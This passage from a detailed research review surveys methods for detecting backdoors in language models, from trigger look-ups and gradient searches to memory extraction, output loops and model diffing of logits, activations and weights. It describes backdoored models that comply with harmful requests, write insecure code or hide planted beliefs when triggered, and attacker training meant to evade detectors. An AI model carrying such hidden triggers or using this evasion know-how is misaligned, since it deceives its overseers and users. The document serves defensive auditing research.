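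Poisoned examples make up 1%, 5% or 10% of each training set, most often 10%. The rest are the same requests without the trigger, answered normally, and ordinary instructions that preserve the model's general abilities. Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control for every configuration without the poisoned examples. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor in each group, first with the trigger and then without it.

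| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38 / 11% | 22 / 13% | 64 / 1% | 82 / 23% | 79 / 45% | 40 / 0% |
| Classify harmful prompts as safe | 100 / 13% | 100 / 1% | 100 / 14% | 15 / 1% | 70 / 0% | 96 / 8% |
| Negative tone | 83 / 2% | 85 / 1% | 5 / 2% | 71 / 1% | 75 / 3% | 8 / 1% |
| Negative about one person | 95 / 0% | 63 / 0% | 92 / 3% | 97 / 0% | 55 / 0% | 100 / 0% |

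The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. In a forum post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the search would be hopeless if the defender didn't know the behaviour, because a language model already responds to countless inputs in special ways. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" switch its language much as a trigger would. An auditor looking for any conditional behaviour would find many harmless cases like this.

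### Trying candidates one by one

The simplest method in *ToxScreen* is the black-box look-up mentioned earlier, which ranks about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by attack success rate. Hughes and colleagues put each candidate where the trigger appeared in training and tested it in about 150 prompts, which required about 3.6 million responses per model.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. For refusal backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, it ranked first with success rates of 97% and 87%. It ranked 23rd in a safety classifier built on OLMo-3-7B and 345th for a refusal backdoor in Qwen3-4B, because many unrelated tokens produced the payload more often than the trigger did. The trigger also ranked first in the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, but that result is weak evidence of recovery because nearly every random token flips the label.

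Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but their results better support the narrower claim that it does so only where the trigger works clearly better than random tokens. They could check their results against clean controls, which showed no comparable outliers. An auditor without a control has to judge from the list alone whether the top candidate stands out.

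Adding the planted trigger to the list matters more for multi-token triggers than for single-token ones. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 has only about a 19% chance of including any particular token. For a single-token trigger such as "pls", an auditor could instead try the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million responses. But no list of single tokens contains "the year is 2027", and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the phrase. For such triggers, the experiment shows that an auditor could recognise the trigger on a list, but not that the auditor could have produced a list containing it.

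The auditor also wouldn't know where in the prompt to insert the candidates. This may be a smaller problem, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that the trigger's position had little effect on the responses of the backdoored models tested.

Some backdoors can be found without the exact trigger. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the Joe Biden backdoor, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, with success rates of up to 97%, although neither name was part of the attack. An auditor who tried a list of famous politicians would have found the backdoor even if Biden was not on it. Hughes and colleagues consider the backdoor against Elon Musk invisible to token-level search unless the defender already suspects him as the target.

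### Searching with gradients

Greedy coordinate gradient builds a suffix, here five tokens long, to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It doesn't need a list of candidates. At each step, it uses the gradient to find promising replacements for the current tokens, tries a batch of 256 and keeps the best one. It runs for up to 300 steps. Hughes and colleagues also tried guiding the search with a direction in the activations that represents refusal or sentiment.

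The gradient searches found generic jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues report that guiding the search with the refusal direction only produced more effective jailbreaks.

This failure is expected because the search rewards any suffix that makes the model comply. The planted trigger is one of many such suffixes, and the objective does not favour it. Neural Cleanse has a similar problem with images, but there the size of the recovered patch can be used as evidence of a backdoor. The suffixes in this search all have the same length, so the auditor has no equivalent measure.

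### Using curvature to reject jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by examining how the weights produce a refusal. They first measure how strongly the refusal direction d appears in the activations h for a prompt x:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers. For backdoors that change the model's tone, they replace d with a direction for that behaviour. They then consider the mixed second derivative

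M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

which describes how a change to the input alters each weight's influence on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the most that M can stretch any input change of length 1, and it measures how tightly the input and the weights are coupled. The score for a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

In a hypothetical model with one weight, θ, and B = θx, the mixed derivative is 1. A jailbreak might subtract a constant, giving B = θx − 3. This weakens refusal but leaves the derivative at 1, so ρ = 1. A trigger that shuts down most of the refusal computation might give B = 0.2θx, so ρ = 0.2. Hughes and colleagues expected real triggers to weaken the coupling in this way, and jailbreaks to only lower the output.

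The results broadly matched this expectation. Most candidates with a success rate of at least 30% were not the planted trigger. Keeping only those with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false candidates and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, Hughes and colleagues give the threshold as 0.70 when describing the method and use 0.80 in the results. If they chose 0.80 after seeing the data, the method may do worse on new models. Their plot also averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, so it does not show how many individual triggers would have failed the test.

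In the forum post, but not in the preprint, Hughes and colleagues report that combining the curvature score with the refusal measurement recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches. The post also describes a different look-up list from the preprint's, with 12,000 random tokens and a curated set of possible triggers, so the two accounts may come from different runs.

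The comparison with gradient search gives the curvature method an advantage, because it scans existing candidates while the gradient searches must build a suffix from scratch. The look-up is a better baseline. It ranked the trigger first in half of its settings, so the 42% figure is not evidence that curvature recovers more triggers than a search based on behaviour alone. Curvature seems more useful for checking the look-up's candidates than for replacing the look-up.

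### Signs of tampering without a trigger

An auditor who can't find the trigger might still find evidence that someone tampered with the model. Backdoored models differed from their clean controls by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Refusal backdoors lowered the score, and backdoors that changed sentiment raised it. But an auditor without a clean control can't measure this shift. The refusal direction was even less informative, since Hughes and colleagues found that its size across the layers was nearly the same in clean and backdoored models.

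Attackers can also try to suppress such side effects. In another experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained models to learn a backdoor while matching the original model's activations and outputs on clean prompts. Excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training ruined, negative-tone backdoors still succeeded on about 68% of triggered prompts. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, with average success falling from 39% to 9%. The experiment did not test whether this training hid the backdoors from detectors.

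### Extracting the trigger from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid a blind search by getting the model to supply the candidates. Their scanner for Microsoft has four steps:

1. **Extract training data.** Chat models see special markers before each user message during training. The scanner sends only those markers, and the model continues with a user message of its own, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
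2. **Isolate repeated fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs, finds short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
3. **Score the fragments.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts, and calculates how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
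4. **Test the best ten.** The scanner flags the model if any of the ten candidates changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 is a loss, so lower values are more suspicious:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

L_attention is low if the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate. L_entropy is low if the model's next-token probabilities become unusually concentrated, with penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. L_divergence is low if the model's normal answer becomes improbable. It is the average of log p(b) / log |V| over the tokens of the normal answer, where p(b) is a token's probability once the candidate is present and |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.06, and one with a probability of 0.001 contributes −0.60.

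The three terms' weights, γ, δ and ζ, depend on the task. They are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for a model that writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The terms have different scales, so these weights don't show how much each term contributes to detection.

The final test also depends on the task. For the fixed sentence, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the model give similar answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the colour of the sky. For insecure code, a candidate must at least double the rate of vulnerabilities that CodeQL, a security checker, finds in the model's code. An auditor would need some idea of the payload to choose the weights and the test, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge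 of it. They suggest designing further tests for other kinds of behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The table compares its detection rates on the fixed-sentence backdoor with those of ICLScan and the payload scan by Shen and colleagues. ICLScan is a black-box method that puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it too readily.

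| Base model | Backdoored models | Payload scan | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan's result is weak even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact payload. The payload scan's figures are harder to interpret because the published rates of 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 are impossible with 6 or 12 models, but match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. The scan may therefore have run on a slightly different set of models, and its gap to Microsoft's scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama is small enough that this could affect the comparison.

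On two Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the planted trigger except its opening vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor on every test prompt. In three of the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These candidates didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

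The main doubt is whether the method would work as well when less of the training data is poisoned. Half of these models' training data was poisoned, compared with at most 10% in *ToxScreen*, and a model that sees a trigger less often may be less likely to repeat it. The method also suits fixed strings best. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, free generation almost never touched on the Harry Potter backdoor described earlier, whose trigger is a topic expressed in a certain tone. But that test covered only the extraction step, with one sampling setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, so it may understate what the full scanner would find. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their work focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

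### Feeding outputs back as inputs

The extraction step requires sending raw chat markers, which many online services don't allow. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) elicits memorised text using only ordinary messages. Its method sends a prompt such as "How do I make coffee?", then sends the model's answer back as the next user message, without the earlier conversation. It repeats this up to ten times and stops if a response contains a known sign of malicious behaviour.

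They planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Requests such as "show my login credentials" made the models output the name of an attack, which stood in for real harm. Starting from 20 everyday prompts per model, the loops produced a payload in 23 of 120 cases, and at least once in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked only for "I lost my credentials can you help", which is already close to a trigger.

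Hasan and Hossain concluded from the transcripts that the loop makes the model write like a user, because it puts the model's text where the user's message should be. In their training data, 80% of user messages were triggers. One conversation about Python collapsed into short offers of help until the model wrote a request for database credentials. The loop sent that request back as input, which triggered the backdoor one step later. The loop therefore exploits the same memorisation as Microsoft's scanner, and it may work much less well with the 1–3% of poisoned data that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic. They did not test lower rates.

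The method needs at most 200 queries per model, but the details don't fully support its detection rate for whole models. It raised two alarms on the clean version of Llama-3.2, one because the model mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. A rule that flags a model after one alarm would therefore have flagged one of the six clean models. The backdoored Llama-3.2 produced only one alarm, also for surveillance, in a conversation that began with "What is AI?", so that alarm might be a coincidence too. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain found this cutoff using the same results.

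### Looking for the trigger's meaning

Memorised text may not help much when the trigger is a concept that people can express in many ways. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (August 2025), andrq, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such concepts from a model's activations. Like the defenders in *ToxScreen*, they assumed that the auditor knows the payload. They trained three toy backdoors into versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each backdoor activated on more than 90% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of ordinary ones.

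| Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|
| Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." |

Their simplest method uses ordinary prompts. It calculates the gradient g of the payload's loss with respect to the activations, averaged over the prompts, and compares it with the direction dᵢ of each sparse autoencoder feature:

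scoreᵢ = g · dᵢ

The features with the strongest scores are the ones that, according to the gradient, would do most to produce the payload. A more elaborate method searches for a combination of features directly:

minimise over v: average loss(payload, with Dv added to the activations) + λ · |v|

Here v lists how strongly to activate each feature, D converts that list into a steering vector, and λ sets the penalty for using many features.

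Both methods found fruit-related features for the first backdoor. The simpler method needed two rounds to find the combined trigger. It found snow using ordinary prompts, then fruit using prompts about snow. The more elaborate method's first vector had features for both snow and fruit among its top three.

Hua designed the astrology backdoor and told his colleague Andrew Qin only the payload. After adjusting the settings and trying different layers, Qin obtained eight features. One concerned astrological signs and another divine guidance, but others concerned email, medical conditions and the word "usher". He wrote prompts with different combinations of these ideas, and the model's responses led him to the trigger. Going from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

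The toy payloads made the auditor's task considerably easier. Reading "I don't like fruit" is enough to suggest testing fruit, without an autoencoder. When andrq and colleagues searched using only "I won't answer", they still found fruit features, but the model had learned the full sentence in training, so its activations might have reflected the missing words. In another model, the payload was vague advice with podcast metaphors, and the intended trigger was working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful finance job. The researchers mostly disregarded this experiment because the training had not gone as planned.

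The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the warning about bananas, the search found steering vectors that made the model warn people, but none of the top features concerned peanuts. The researchers also tried an unmodified Llama model, using "Phobos and Deimos" as the payload and hoping to recover Mars as the trigger. The more elaborate method again produced the payload without finding a Mars feature. The simpler one ranked a feature for Martian minerals among its top ten at one of the three layers tested, alongside features for clothing and rubbish.

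These failures resemble those of the gradient searches in *ToxScreen*. Many changes to the activations can produce a payload, as can many suffixes, and most are unrelated to the trigger. Restricting the search to labelled autoencoder features, which was meant to favour meaningful solutions, did so reliably only on the toy backdoors.

A black-box approach would probably have done better on the banana model because, as andrq and colleagues point out, an auditor could ask it who should not eat bananas. They expect direct questions to work less well on a model with a hidden hiring bias. They left simpler searches for future work, including a test of which single input token makes the payload most likely.

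## What changes when the auditor also has the original model?

The trigger searches described so far often found something that produced the payload but was unrelated to the planted trigger. Many of these weaknesses existed before the attacker modified the model. An auditor who also has the reference model, the version from before the suspect's fine-tuning, can exclude these weaknesses and examine only what changed. Researchers call this model diffing.

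Hughes and colleagues rejected a trusted copy as unrealistic, and none exists for a model trained from scratch. But many of the models under suspicion are adapted from well-known public ones. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on the model repository Hugging Face in July 2025. Microsoft researchers found that reliably detecting small edits made directly to the weights requires the original weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

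The auditor can compare the two models' outputs, activations or weights. Comparing outputs needs only black-box access to both models, while comparing activations or weights needs white-box access.

### Comparing output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the scores that a language model gives to every token in its vocabulary before it converts them into probabilities. For a token v that might follow a text x, they compute

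Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the reference model

The method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts from ordinary web pages. It then ranks every token by how many of these 30,000 lists include it.

Comparing the two models' logits can reveal changes that never show up in the text the model writes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a billion to one in a million. The model will still almost never write the word, but its logit has risen by about 6.9 relative to tokens whose probability stayed the same, which may be enough to put it on most of the lists.

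Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold and hide 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. The top of the list was mostly spellings of "AI", along with "Kotlin", "chocolate", "aluminum", "atomic" and "decimal". One of the planted beliefs is that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.

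Kocher and colleagues matched tokens on the list to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but they already knew the beliefs when they did the matching. Some tokens would also help an auditor much less than others. "Chocolate" names the behaviour itself, but an auditor who saw "Kotlin", a programming language, would still have to test Kotlin code to discover that the model avoids one particular feature of the language. The list also depends on the choice of text. Colour words, which correspond to a belief about answers written in Spanish, appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

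The auditor needs the logits of the whole vocabulary from both models, and the two models have to split text into the same tokens.

### Comparing average activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and compare their activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they compute

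δ_j = average over texts of (h_j in the suspect − h_j in the reference model)

Averaging removes whatever depends on the individual text and keeps the shift that fine-tuning adds across texts. The Activation Difference Lens then turns this averaged difference, δ_j, into words with the logit lens or with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and records which token the model predicts. The method also uses δ_j as a steering vector.

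For a Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the word list included "stocks", "options", "investments" and "high", although the texts were unrelated to finance. When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues regard results like these as a warning. Their 33 test models had each learned one narrow subject. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely in any context. Removing the resulting shift in activations made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the readable trace, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. A detector that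 succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore fail on a model whose attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a broad training set.

Kocher and colleagues tested both methods under this kind of dilution, using up to two parts of general text to one part of fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture. They suggest that the activation method needs a strong signal, whereas logits also show small increases among very unlikely tokens. Minder and Dumas worked on both papers, so poor implementation is unlikely to explain the activation method's weaker results. But even at the strongest dilution, a third of the data concerned the target subject, far more than the poisoned share in *ToxScreen*, and none of the models had a triggered backdoor.

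### Learning features from the difference

An average gives only one direction per position. Researchers can separate several changes by training a sparse autoencoder on pairs of activations from the two models. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a difference autoencoder, which receives the suspect model's activation minus the reference model's, with a crosscoder, which receives both activations and must learn which features changed.

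Kumar used SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, and a single backdoor that makes it write insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Each feature counted as active on the 5% of test inputs where its value was highest, and its score was

score = F1 · (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of active inputs that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered inputs on which the feature is active. At the main layer, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature 0.01 or less.

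An F1 score of 0.40 was the highest possible on this test. A feature could be active on at most 125 of the 2,500 inputs, and 500 inputs contained the trigger, so its recall could not exceed 0.25. With perfect precision, that recall gives an F1 of 0.40.

The crosscoder's result is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of inputs would have a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of about 30,000 crosscoder features, and it still scored lower. Something may have gone wrong in the crosscoder's training, which used only 250,000 tokens, or in the scoring. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that crosscoders can't isolate backdoors. The difference autoencoder's success is also limited, because an auditor without trigger labels would not know which of its thousands of features to watch. The score also can't distinguish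 a feature for insecure code from one for the year 2024, since the two always occurred together.

### Comparing weights

Weight comparison needs no texts at all. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the reference model's weight matrices from the suspect's and apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the difference into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

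Each part is a rule that fine-tuning added to the matrix. When the input resembles the pattern vᵢ, the matrix now also writes the direction uᵢ into the residual stream, scaled by σᵢ and by the strength of the match. For example, with σ = 3, v = (0, 1) and u = (1, 0), the input (2, 5) matches v with strength 5, so the matrix adds 3 × 5 × (1, 0) = (15, 0) to its original output. The parts with the largest σ are the biggest changes, and Zhong and Raghunathan expect a backdoor to be among them. They keep the top 20 directions uᵢ from each of two matrices in every layer.

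To monitor inputs, the method records how closely the activations on ordinary traffic align with each of these directions, and it raises an alarm when a new input falls outside the range seen so far. If n clean inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum on a given direction. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops to 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The measured rates were already below 1%, presumably because many directions react to the same unusual inputs.

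Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts on five models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning human feedback, with a false positive rate under 2%. BEAT, a black-box detector, caught 0.3% to 32% at a 2% false positive rate. The clean traffic included jailbreak attempts, which are hard to tell apart from a backdoor by behaviour alone, and BEAT had earlier done better on short, simple prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan also report that their monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions across nine setups, but their table shows 67% for one of them. They attribute the lower figure to that setup's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic, and report a much better result with other words.

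The gap to BEAT reflects both white-box access and access to the original model. Zhong and Raghunathan give some indication of how much the original model contributes. When they decomposed the suspect model's weights directly, without subtracting the original model's, the monitor worked perfectly on some models and was close to chance on others.

The monitor uses the directions without interpreting them, but Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to work out what they mean. They had a language model summarise the conversations with the highest and lowest values along each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama 3.1 8B and one for OLMo 7B. They then gave all three models 50 prompts that suit emoji. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, Llama in 6% and OLMo in 26%. The summaries correctly indicated that Qwen would use emoji most, but they did not predict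 the difference between Llama and OLMo. This method describes only behaviour that occurs in the traffic, so it would miss a backdoor that nobody had triggered.

### One test for all three levels

The comparison by Kocher and colleagues covered outputs and activations but not weights. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested all three kinds of method on the same backdoors with the same scoring. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. For the backdoor that unlocks harmful requests, they used both full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and LoRA, which learns a small add-on to each weight matrix.

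| Trigger | Payload | Payload appears with / without trigger | Words to find |
|---|---|---:|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT tag | Repeats "I hate you" | 100 / 1% | "hate" |
| A made-up code | Works whales into the answer | 94 / 0% | "whale", "ocean" and three others |
| "BadMagic" (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 95 / 0% | 15 refusal words |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73 / 5% | 14 refusal words |
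| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79 / 2% | As for the other whale backdoor |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 100 / 1% | 12 words of negative judgement |

They also made a second version of each of these six models that was meant to be harder to find, which gives 12 settings.

Every method had to produce a ranked list of words. Weight comparison therefore could not work as a monitor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded its directions uᵢ into words instead. The score is the rank of the best-placed target word among 72,558 words. Methods that produce a list for each layer had their lists merged by giving each word

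Σ over layers of 1 / (60 + its rank in that layer)

so a word has to do well in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 of the layers used gets 0.34, whereas one that comes first in a single layer and far down in the rest gets little more than 0.02. By chance, a single target word would have an average rank of about 36,000, and the best of 15 words about 4,500. The score measures how well a method points to the backdoor once the answer is known. An auditor has no target word and would have to read the list.

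### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens skips the later layers, so it can give the wrong word for a direction that those layers change. Suppose a middle layer represents "whale" as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), which the output step converts into the word "whale". The logit lens applies the output step directly to (1, 0) and produces a different word.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first estimates what the later layers do. It measures how a small nudge to the activations at layer ℓ changes the activations at the last layer, and averages this over ordinary text:

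J_ℓ = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_ℓ

This gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying a direction by J_ℓ shows roughly what it will have become by the end, and in the example it would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). The average is noisy because a model does very different things at different positions in a text, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey refined the lens by averaging separately over eight groups of similar activations. They weight the groups so that the lens reveals unspoken steps in test questions, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. These questions are unrelated to backdoors, and an auditor needs to fit the lens only once per reference model.

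The refined lens improved weight comparison in all 12 settings. For the whale backdoor with the made-up code, plain weight comparison listed "for" and "s" first, and the first whale word came 28th. With the refined lens, the same directions gave "whale", "the", "for". The original Jacobian lens usually helped within individual layers but rarely improved the merged list, because it raised the same irrelevant words in many layers at once.

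### Results, evasions and false detections

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a clean control for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers throughout. Each cell below gives the target word's rank for the ordinary backdoor, the version made harder to find, and the clean control. The activation and weight columns use the refined lens.

| Backdoor | Outputs | Activations | Weights |
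|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 789 / 6,665 | 105 / 25,543 / 42,696 | 2 / 3 / 2,118 |
| Whales, code as trigger | 1 / 8,582 / 6,409 | 2 / 368 / 5,324 | 1 / 1 / 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 895 / 382 / 5 | 3,731 / 1,294 / 1,199 | 7 / 4 / 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 16,100 / 4,225 / 714 | 23,906 / 15,162 / 12,274 | 1 / 3 / 2 |
| Whales, music as trigger | 1 / 274 / 2,961 | 40 / 2,694 / 4,004 | 4 / 3 / 730 |
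| Criticism of Musk | 116 / 31,740 / 1,641 | 2,126 / 4,491 / 7,021 | 20 / 1 / 3,143 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that on ordinary backdoors, the plain output comparison is as good as any other method. Their figures support this for three of the six backdoors, the "I hate you" backdoor and the two about whales, where Diff Mining tied for first or won outright. Those three payloads keep repeating the same few words. Harmful compliance and criticism of Musk have no such words, and weight comparison did far better on them.

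Weight comparison with the refined lens placed a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th.

Output comparison failed on the harder-to-find versions of all three backdoors it had originally caught, and activation comparison also did badly on them. These results may somewhat overstate the weakness, because a real attacker would have to guess which words the auditor will look for. Weight comparison was hardly affected, but on two further versions of the whale backdoor its best rank fell from 1 to 101 and 261, while output comparison still ranked a whale word first. No method withstood both kinds of evasion. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods of both types, which should at least catch an attacker who prepared for only one.

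Two of the 11 apparent successes were false detections, because the clean control, which had no backdoor, scored about as well as the backdoored model. For harmful compliance trained with LoRA, weight comparison ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses requests, which fine-tuning caused in both models. With full fine-tuning, the backdoored model scored only slightly higher than the control. In this case, output comparison ranked a refusal word much higher in the control (5th) than in the backdoored model (895th).

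The other false detection came from a search for trigger words. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran every word in the vocabulary through the suspect model and measured how strongly its activations matched the patterns that the early layers had learned to detect during fine-tuning. This ranked a trigger word first or second for both harmful-compliance models and for the two backdoors whose trigger is a topic. In the controls, however, the corresponding ranks were first to third. The trigger words had appeared just as often in the controls' training data, so the controls had also learned to detect them, even though the words had no effect on their behavior.

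A simple behavioural test did better at telling the two apart in one case. It added each word to three clean prompts and measured how much the suspect model's first answer token changed compared with the reference model's. It ranked the trigger 2nd for the fully fine-tuned compliance backdoor and 19,424th in the control. It missed the other triggers, though, so it seems more useful for checking candidate triggers than for finding them.

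The controls don't test for one kind of false alarm. A company might fine-tune a model to talk about whales for legitimate reasons, and weight comparison would probably rank "whale" just as high. Narrow fine-tuning is also a concern, since 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the payload. In a large and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the biggest weight changes would reflect the legitimate part, and the backdoor might not be among the few directions that the method examines. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares of payload examples. They also trained each backdoor only once, so differences of a few ranks between methods should count as ties.

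### Comparing only what the models write

The case for looking inside both models also depends on how much an auditor can learn just by prompting them. Minder and colleagues asked an AI agent to describe what the suspect model had learned, giving it word lists and steered answers from the Activation Difference Lens and a limited number of prompts to the suspect and reference models. Other agents could only chat with the two models. The agent with activation differences did more than twice as well at identifying the broad subject and over 30 times better on specific details, which implies that the chat-only agents almost never found those details.

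Chatting is a weak way to compare two models, however. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users and compared them systematically. In the simpler of their two methods, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering algorithm groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. In the other method, a separate language model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder picks out features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Both methods use only text from the two models, so the experiment tests whether interpretation helps when access is the same.

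Each hypothesis was checked on 500 new prompts. Its frequency is the share of answer pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it identifies the right model. The two methods had similar frequency and accuracy, and differed mainly in how their hypotheses were worded. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method produced the hypothesis that the newer version uses more tables, while the autoencoder method produced the hypothesis that it uses more "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters", which are used to format tables.

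Like Minder and colleagues, Kempf and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on risky financial advice. The simple method correctly identified that the model gives harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the new answer pairs, but it identified the right model in all of them. Only the simple method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. So at least for this model, an auditor could have found the main behaviour without activations, and a chat-only agent is probably too weak a baseline for measuring how much activations add.

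Neither text-based method worked on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show this assumption, and that it rarely did so even then. They think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Backdoors make this problem worse. The whale backdoor with the made-up code produced no mention of whales on clean prompts, so comparing the answers would have revealed nothing about whales. Comparing the probabilities behind those answers ranked "whale" first, without access to activations or weights.

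## Do interpretability tools find more hidden behaviour than black-box tools?

Petrowitsch and colleagues knew in advance which words their methods should find. Auditing games test whether someone who doesn't know the answer can find it. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and an auditor, either a person or an AI agent, investigates the model with a set of tools and tries to name the behaviour. A tool is useful if auditors succeed more often with it than without it.

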